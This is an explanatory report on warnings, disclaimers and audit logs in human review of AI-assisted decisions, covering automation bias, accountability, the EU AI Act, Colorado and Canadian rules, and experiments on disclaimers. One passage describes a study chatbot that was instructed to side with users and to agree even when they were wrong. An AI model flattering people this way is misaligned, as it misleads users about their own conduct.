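# Warning messages and audit logs for human review of AI-assisted decisions

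## What warnings and logs are for

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system produces a recommendation, a score or a draft, and a person, the decision-maker, decides what to do with it. Because the output is sometimes wrong, organisations commonly add warnings and audit logs as safeguards. A warning is an on-screen message to the decision-maker that the output may contain an error. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what the system received and produced and what people did with the output. The organisation keeps the log for later reviewers, meaning anyone who examines the decision afterwards, such as a supervisor, an auditor, a court or a regulator.

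A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a week. A model reads each application with its supporting documents and recommends paying or refusing it, and a caseworker decides. The recommendation is wrong on 50 of the claims, but nobody in the office knows which ones.

US states are increasingly using AI to run benefit programmes and cut caseloads, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied how a chatbot's suggestions affect the accuracy of caseworkers who advise people on programmes such as food stamps.

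### One decision from start to finish

The model recommends that the office refuse a claim from a cleaner who works irregular hours, giving the reason that her income is above the limit. Her income is actually below the limit, but the model has counted a single payment of back wages as regular monthly pay.

The caseworker's screen shows two messages. The one at the foot of the page states that AI recommendations can be wrong. This is a general notice, a fixed message that appears with every output, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The second message, beside the income figure, states that this month's income is more than double last month's and that the payslips need checking. This is an output-specific warning, which appears only when something about the output or the case suggests an error.

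The caseworker has forty claims to clear that day, and she clicks "refuse" without opening the payslips. An override is a decision that departs from what the system advised or warned. The term is ambiguous here because she followed the system's advice but overrode its warning. A line beneath the button states that she has checked the recommendation and takes responsibility for the decision, and her click also records her agreement to that statement. Such a statement by a named person is a sign-off, and this one is false. The software then logs the claim number, the recommendation, the messages on screen, the caseworker's name, her decision and the time, 16:10.

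In October a tribunal hears the woman's appeal and asks why the office treated one payment of back wages as monthly income. The office retrieves the log entry, which records the recommendation and the time of the click, but not whether anyone opened the payslips or which rule the caseworker thought she was applying. The caseworker has decided several thousand claims since and does not remember this one.

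The warning could have helped only in the minute before the caseworker clicked, and only if she read it and acted on it. The log could not help the claimant in March, and even a fuller one would not by itself have made the caseworker open the payslips. The log was needed seven months later, when the tribunal asked why she had refused the claim. Nothing in it was relevant to that question, and a more prominent warning would not have provided the answer.

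### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The caseworker's mistake was overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Recommendation is right (950 claims a week) | Recommendation is wrong (50 claims a week) |
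|---|---|---|
| Caseworker follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Caseworker rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

These terms describe behaviour rather than feelings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is observable behaviour in each case. A caseworker can thoroughly distrust the model and still follow it because the queue is long. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as something people do. It traces the pairing of overreliance and underreliance to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures.

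Both failures lead to wrong decisions. If the caseworkers follow every recommendation, the office makes 50 wrong decisions a week. If they become suspicious and catch all 50 errors, but also reject one in twenty of the sound recommendations, the office still makes 47 or 48 wrong decisions, so it gains almost nothing from the extra checking.

The rate at which caseworkers agree with the model does not show any of this. If 50 of the model's 1,000 recommendations in a week are wrong and caseworkers reject exactly those 50, every decision is right. If they reject 50 sound ones instead, 100 decisions are wrong. Agreement is 95% in both cases. Raees and Papangelis object to agreement as a measure because it does not show whether people were right to agree.

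People do underrely on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with help from two AI systems, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The systems misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the correct answer, and this rate rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a far more serious case, the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

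Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. It is one cause of overreliance; a wish to save time is another. (Kahn and colleagues use the term differently, for each instance of following incorrect advice.) Automation bias leads to two sorts of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the caseworker did in March. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. An example would be the caseworker never looking for a missing document because the model had overlooked it. Output-specific warnings can also lead to errors of omission, since a caseworker who is used to seeing them may assume that a screen without one has no problems.

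A fairly accurate model may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A caseworker in the benefits office sees nineteen sound recommendations for every bad one, and so gets little practice at spotting bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when they already thought well of AI or when correcting it took extra work, as it does for a caseworker who has to open the payslips.

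### The trial of 44 physicians

Training, the obvious remedy, still leaves much room for error, as a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 shows. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

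Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

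In *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered a diagnostic reasoning score as the trial's main outcome. Physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top choice and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Difference after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
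|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the gap on the other three would be about twice as wide, or roughly 23 points on the reasoning score before adjustment.

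The trial is small, and its design limits what can be concluded from it. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, not AI with no AI. Every participant had taken the course, so the result can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped a little or not at all. Half the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, compared with one in twenty at the benefits office. Still, the wrong advice lowered the scores of qualified people who had recently been taught to doubt the tool and were completely free to ignore it.

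Experience seems to protect people only partly from wrong AI suggestions. The clearest experimental estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

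Some evidence suggests that a warning can recover part of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which a case-specific accuracy cue and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy together raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Who has to answer for the decision

When a warning fails, it is still possible to ask someone about it. This is usually called accountability, a word people use loosely for anything from openness to good management. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more narrowly, and more usefully here, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the benefits office, this means that someone with the standing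 to do so can ask a named caseworker for her reasons, she must give them, and she may face consequences as a result.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. The sanction need not be formal, come from the forum itself or actually be imposed. Many ombudsmen, for example, are effective even though they cannot punish anyone.

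On this definition, a log does not make anyone accountable. Bovens says the same of transparency in general, which gives a forum information it needs but does not guarantee that any forum will scrutinise it. If the benefits office published every log entry but no one had the power to question caseworkers about them, the office would be transparent, but its caseworkers would not be accountable.

Accountability can also affect conduct in advance because, as Bovens notes, people anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust what they do. A caseworker who expects her supervisor to ask about the payslips has a reason to open them. A log may therefore serve part of a warning's purpose, but only if she can see that someone reads it.

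The actor is often hard to identify. The caseworker clicked the button, but a manager set the target of forty claims a day, someone else chose the model, and a supplier built it. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold responsible the organisation as a body, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each individual for their own contribution. He considers individual accountability the most morally adequate. It also requires the most detailed log, because the forum has to be able to separate the caseworker's contribution from her manager's.

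Forums also differ in what they need to know. The tribunal wants the reason for one refusal, while an auditor may want to know how often caseworkers reject sound advice. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) builds on Bovens to argue for reviewability, which means that organisations should keep records that let someone later assess both single decisions and the process behind them. It identifies a failure that fits the benefits office well, "unwitting opacity", in which the people running a system do not think to record the organisational facts a reviewer will need. The paper argues that recording everything would not solve this, because a mass of irrelevant material can obscure as much as missing records do.

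Logs often leave out the reason for an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds this gap in the records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. Such a record can contain everything developers need to reproduce a fault and still be useless in a dispute.

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) looked for the same gap in 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule the platform applied. The proportion is rough because the sample is small and a language model did the coding, though Brandes checked it. But the sole purpose of these statements was to give reasons, which ordinary software logs are not designed to do.

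Brandes proposes that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see the limits of what it settles, work through it again or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. The entry from March doesn't let a reader explain the decision. The record must also be true, and software can't establish that by checking whether the fields are complete. The caseworker's sign-off would pass such a check, although she never opened the payslips.

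## What the law requires

An organisation that uses AI-assisted decisions may have a legal duty to keep a log and another to make sure that the people overseeing the system can catch its errors. These duties are easy to confuse. If staff at the benefits office made decisions carelessly, the office could still satisfy the logging duty by recording them accurately, but the log would do nothing for oversight.

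The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes both duties. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits and many used in hiring and credit scoring. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits office were in the EU, its supplier would be the provider and the office would be the deployer. The caseworker would have no duties under the Act.

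### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to its preamble, the regulation delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national bodies to check compliance were slow to be set up.

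*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, sets out the two start dates that now apply. Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. The benefits office is in the first group, but it may have longer if it already uses its model by then, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. Cuatrecasas notes that the amendment clarifies who can use this grace period.

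The amendment also weakened a training duty. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. It now requires them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy. An organisation can do this without showing that anyone became better at spotting errors.

### What the system must be able to log

The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the official text, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes in the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. These purposes all concern how the system behaves and do not include explaining a refusal to the claimant, so an office could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to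 explain that refusal to a tribunal.

For most systems the article does not list any fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

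Compliance guides sometimes misstate the logging requirements. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished internal guide, presents the minimum for biometric systems as the rule for every high-risk system. Under that rule, a benefits office would have to log a reference database it doesn't have, but could still omit the AI system's recommendation.

### What the overseer must know and be able to do

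Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the provider knows that its model misclassifies back pay as regular income, and that people may lose benefits as a result, this belongs in the instructions. However, the instructions go to the office, and Article 13 does not require anyone to show this warning on the caseworker's screen.

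Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias", particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

The Act does not specify how to produce this awareness, so a provider might point to a general notice, a training module or a paragraph in the manual. Awareness is also a weak goal. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores despite their training.

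Most of Article 14 concerns what a system's design allows its overseers to do. Article 26 places the matching duty on the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. That list does not mention time, so a claimant's lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to open the payslips, while an office with a target of forty claims a day could argue that it does not.

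The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The minimum log for these systems must identify the verifiers, but it need not record what each concluded or when. The log could therefore look the same whether the second verifier checked the match separately or simply agreed with the first.

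### How long the logs must last

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep theirs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

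The cleaner's hearing came seven months after the refusal, so an office that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum would have had nothing to retrieve. Six months is hardly an "appropriate" period when the office's decisions can be appealed for longer, but the Act leaves the office to work this out. A safer rule is to keep logs until the last date on which anyone can challenge a decision, plus the time a case takes to be heard. California's SB 524, on AI-written police reports, avoids the problem by requiring the first draft to be kept for as long as the official report.

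Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but this requirement does not cover logs. A later reviewer might therefore find a full description of how the model worked but no record of what it recommended in a particular case.

### The duty and the evidence are often in different hands

Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the organisation's control. This limit matters when the model runs on someone else's servers. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The company using the system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of it. Business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but omits the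 model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds that affected the result. If the supplier updates the model between March and October, the office may not be able to tell which version was used to assess the claim.

An organization that uses an AI system (the "deployer") remains responsible for the decisions it makes with it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when it relies on the system's output for a decision that significantly harms them. This right applies to most systems listed in Annex III. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer can't retrieve records that nobody kept, so it needs to secure access to version records and change logs in the purchase contract.

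Colorado's new law requires the deployer to disclose, after an adverse decision, the system's version number and the sources of the personal data it used. IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations* explains that this duty applies only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information. The limit is fair to the deployer, but it means that a person who lost a job or a loan gets an incomplete explanation when the developer has left information out.

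### Colorado's presumption that the output mattered

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. From 1 January 2027, the new Act covers "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. It applies only to technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" such a decision, so an organisation could argue in its defence that the software only made a suggestion and a person decided.

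The Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November, make the defence harder. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a commentary for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends something about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision.

The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the human review. The rules recognise evidence that:

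- the decision-maker independently examined substantial material besides the AI output
- the schedule left enough time for that examination
- the decision-maker's role allowed them to carry it out
- the decision-maker knew the subject well enough to judge
- the organisation decided against the output

Rule 6.3 applies this to a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still holds because the manager saw the scores while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply hired the top name on the list, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

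If the caseworker's March decision fell under these rules, the presumption would apply because the log shows that the recommendation was on her screen when she clicked "refuse". Nothing in the entry would help the office rebut it. In her sign-off, she states that she checked the recommendation, but she does not identify anything else she looked at. The daily target of forty claims would also count against the office on whether she had enough time. An ordinary system log can therefore weaken the case of the organisation that keeps it and help the claimant.

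Evidence that staff overrode the system's advice suggests that they were free to disagree, but it doesn't show that they disagreed in the right cases. An employer could also manufacture such evidence by rejecting a few sound recommendations.

The presumption is also narrower than a general duty of oversight. As Staney points out, it determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If an employer rebuts it by showing that the output did not materially influence the decision, the law's disclosure duties do not apply. The European Act, by contrast, requires deployers of high-risk systems to provide careful human review whether or not the output influenced anyone.

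Where the Colorado law applies, the deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the tool's role in it. A person who asks for more information must get it within 15 days. If they ask for a human review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist in it. The reviewer therefore needs the original documents, because relying on a log that holds only the model's summary of them would make the review AI-assisted. Companies can refuse some requests for review, and the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

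*Colorado narrows its AI law and replaces 2024 rules*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, gives a three-year retention period. That would have been more than long enough to cover the cleaner's appeal.

Business groups objected to both the timetable and the presumption. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked that the duties begin at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The Attorney General's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this offer does not bind future enforcement and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. The complaint about timing is somewhat reasonable, since the office adopted the rules six weeks before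 the law takes effect.

Enforcement of Colorado's law will be limited at first. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. A court order has also suspended enforcement while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges the law. According to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, xAI sued in April over the 2024 version. Staney reports that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, and that in early December the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Nobody knows yet how much evidence a rebuttal will require.

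### Canada's rules for government and banks

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal departments. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including models that only make recommendations. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels based on how seriously its decisions could affect people. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also document decisions, explain them to the people affected and monitor the system's results.

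A department can easily record that a human made the final decision, and can meet that requirement without any real review. If its only proof of human involvement is a name beside each outcome, it has shown only who clicked, which doesn't establish that the person reviewed the case.

Canadian banks and insurers face a separate deadline of 1 May 2027, when the federal banking supervisor's guideline on model risk, E-23, takes effect. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that they had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. Under E-23, the supervisor expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and validate and monitor them. These records describe a model over its working life, so a bank could have all of them and still be unable to reconstruct why a loan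 officer refused a particular applicant.

### Why a complete log does not prove effective oversight

An auditor can check the logging duty from the log alone, by confirming that the system records the right events and that old entries are still retrievable. To test whether oversight is effective, the auditor must know which recommendations were wrong and how many of those the caseworkers caught. The benefits office's log doesn't mark wrong recommendations, so someone has to redo a sample of claims from the original documents, or plant known errors and count how many the caseworkers find.

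Richer logs would help to some extent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. According to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and system events do not reveal these. The paper is convincing about what later reviewers need, but its reading of Article 12 is more doubtful, because the article specifies a record of human involvement only for biometric systems. Even a trace of the whole interaction would have limits, since it could show that the caseworker had the payslips open for two minutes but not that she noticed the back pay.

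An organisation therefore needs separate evidence for each duty. The table lists the main duties and the records that would help show compliance with each. The laws do not require most of these records.

| Duty | Who bears it | Record that would help show it was met |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | Log specification, with entries from the live system that match it |
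| Supply instructions on accuracy, risks and oversight (Article 13) | Provider | Dated instructions for the version in use |
| Make effective oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Tests in which typical users had to find known errors, with the results |
| Have two people separately verify a biometric match (Article 14(5)) | Deployer | Each person's own finding, with the time, entered before they saw the other's |
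| Assign capable overseers and support them (Article 26) | Deployer | Names, training results, written authority to reject outputs, and caseloads |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Deletion schedule, and a successful retrieval of an old entry |
| Explain the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision (Colorado) | Deployer, relying partly on the developer's information | Dated copy of the explanation, with the system version |
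| Complete a requested human review within 45 days, without AI (Colorado) | Deployer | Dates of the request and the result, documents consulted, and the reviewer's reasons |
| Rebut the presumption of material influence (Colorado; optional) | Deployer | Other information the decision-maker examined, time available, authority and expertise, and past decisions against the output |
| Have a person make the final decision at the two highest impact levels (Canada's directive) | Federal department | The official's name and reasons, with the evidence they relied on |

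## General notices that the AI can be wrong

A general notice is the easiest safeguard for an organisation to add. One line at the foot of the caseworker's screen covers all 1,000 recommendations a week, and nobody has to know which 50 are wrong. But because the same line appears beside the 950 correct recommendations, it gives the caseworker no reason to check one claimant's payslips rather than another's.

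A general notice that the AI can be wrong prevents a wrong refusal only if the caseworker sees it, understands that it applies to the recommendation in front of her, believes that the risk is worth her time, checks the recommendation, finds the error, and changes her decision as a result. If caseworkers got past each of these six steps four times in five, the notice would prevent only about a quarter of wrong refusals.

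*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, groups these steps into three: scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. A general notice directly affects only scepticism, and a caseworker who doubts a recommendation may still follow it, or may open the payslips and miss the back pay.

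The review concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to use but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Cues that show where a system tends to fail look more promising. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in related settings, because field studies are rare. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a notice fails in one of these studies, it is therefore often impossible to tell which of these three steps went wrong.

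### Seeing, believing and checking

People can remember a notice well, at least in an experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion, 97.8% of participants who saw an AI label before their chat recalled it afterwards. However, 29.5% of the control group, who were shown no label, also reported seeing one.

Self-reports are an unreliable measure of a notice's influence. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) asked 52 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of short advisory texts. Texts with a disclaimer averaged between 3.23 and 3.40, depending on its position and typeface. Texts without one averaged 3.12, so people reported nearly as much influence when there was no disclaimer. The survey is small and exploratory, but it is a good reason not to evaluate a notice by asking staff whether it affects them.

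Even when people believe a warning, they may not act on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some people saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Two longer banners warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both longer banners lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

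The researchers conclude that warnings may offer a false sense of protection, which is slightly stronger than their results support. The longer banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. These effects are similar in size, but only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The confidence intervals for the drop in belief extend to about 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the study had set as its smallest effect of interest, so a small benefit is still possible. Flattery may also be harder to discount than a wrong income figure, because it concerns a person's view of themselves.

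The organisation may also undermine its own notice. Blanchard and colleagues point out that whoever posts the disclaimer usually promotes the system too, and that calling a tool reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its output as checked. A caseworker who was told at her induction that the model had passed extensive testing has a reason to discount the disclaimer at the foot of the screen.

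Checking can fail as well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot, yet overreliance persisted. Some used the same chatbot to confirm its answer. At the benefits office, the equivalent would be rereading the model's summary of the payslips, which would contain the same mistake about the back pay.

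### A trial of ChatGPT's own warning

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) is the most direct test of a familiar notice, and it found no effect. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. For each case, students chose a diagnosis, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT explaining why the other was correct, and could then switch. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the feedback with or without a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

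Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Applied to the 15.3% baseline, that interval gives a rate of roughly 8% to 32% with the warning, so the results are consistent with the warning either halving or doubling how often students take advice.

The trial could not measure overreliance because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The students also took little notice of ChatGPT. Their average weight of advice, a measure that runs from 0 for ignoring advice to 1 for adopting it fully, was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier studies of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower that trust.

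The one possible effect of the warning was that more students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning gave an explanation, compared with 51% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). If the difference is real, a notice might give later reviewers more explanations to read, even if it doesn't change any decisions.

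### A disclaimer that helped on one task

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right about half the time. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

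One group received plain advice. The other three each received one of these interventions:

- a fixed disclaimer after the advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information" and adding that the model might not know the full context
- highlighting of words about which the model was uncertain
- an implicit answer, meaning advice that argued for an answer without stating it

The experiment measures reliance only where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, because a person who already agrees has no choice to make. On the logic questions, the participant could then switch to the model's answer or not, and the advice would either improve the answer or fail to. Switching from one wrong option to another counts as overreliance. This gives three measures:

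- **Relative LLM reliance:** of the cases where the advice would have improved the answer, the share in which the participant followed it. A low value means underreliance.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the advice would not have improved the answer, the share in which the participant rejected it. A low value means overreliance.
- **Appropriate reliance ratio:** the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, or relative LLM reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance). A value of 1 means that people follow both equally often.

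Without any intervention, participants followed good advice 66% of the time and rejected bad advice 44% of the time. They therefore followed bad advice 56% of the time, and 0.66 ÷ 0.56 gives a ratio of about 1.17. With the disclaimer, they followed 71% of the good advice and 44% of the bad, and the ratio rose to 1.62. (The published ratios come from unrounded figures.)

| Logic questions | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
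|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer's ratio differed significantly from that of plain advice (p = 0.04). The disclaimer was also the only intervention under which people who followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good.

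The ratio can mislead if it is read alone. Someone who follows 2% of good advice and 1% of bad advice scores 2.0, better than any group in the experiment, while ignoring nearly all the good advice. Highlighting shows a milder version of this problem. Its ratio is higher than that of plain advice, but participants also followed less of the good advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. At the benefits office, where nineteen in twenty recommendations are right, rejecting more good advice in order to reject more bad advice would probably produce more wrong decisions than it prevented.

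The highlighting was based on the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. It coloured a token red if the natural logarithm of its probability was below −1 (a probability below about 37%), and pink if the logarithm was between −1 and −0.5 (about 37% to 61%). These probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording, so red text is a poor guide to what needs checking. A model can give low probabilities to the words of a true statement because there are several ways to phrase it, and high probabilities to the words of a false one.

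### Why the disclaimer did not help with the beans

For the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5. No natural cutoff marks when a shift becomes reliance, so Bo and colleagues repeated the analysis with three thresholds.

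| What counts as following the advice | Ratio with plain advice | Ratio with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any move towards it (above 0.01) | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| More than half way (above 0.5) | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Almost complete adoption (above 0.99) | 1.45 | 1.91 |

In every row, the ratio is higher with the disclaimer, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The paper suggests that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have adopted it as a shortcut while others ignored it. A simpler possibility is that "Verify this information" helps only people who are able to do so. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, whereas many of the beans in a jar are hidden from view.

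The logic result rests on two questions and could be luck. The experiment compared twelve such ratios with those for plain advice, across three interventions and four ways of measuring, and only this one passed a threshold that one comparison in twenty passes by chance. Participants' final accuracy did not differ significantly between any intervention and plain advice, so any improvement the disclaimer made in their reliance decisions came without a detectable gain in correct answers.

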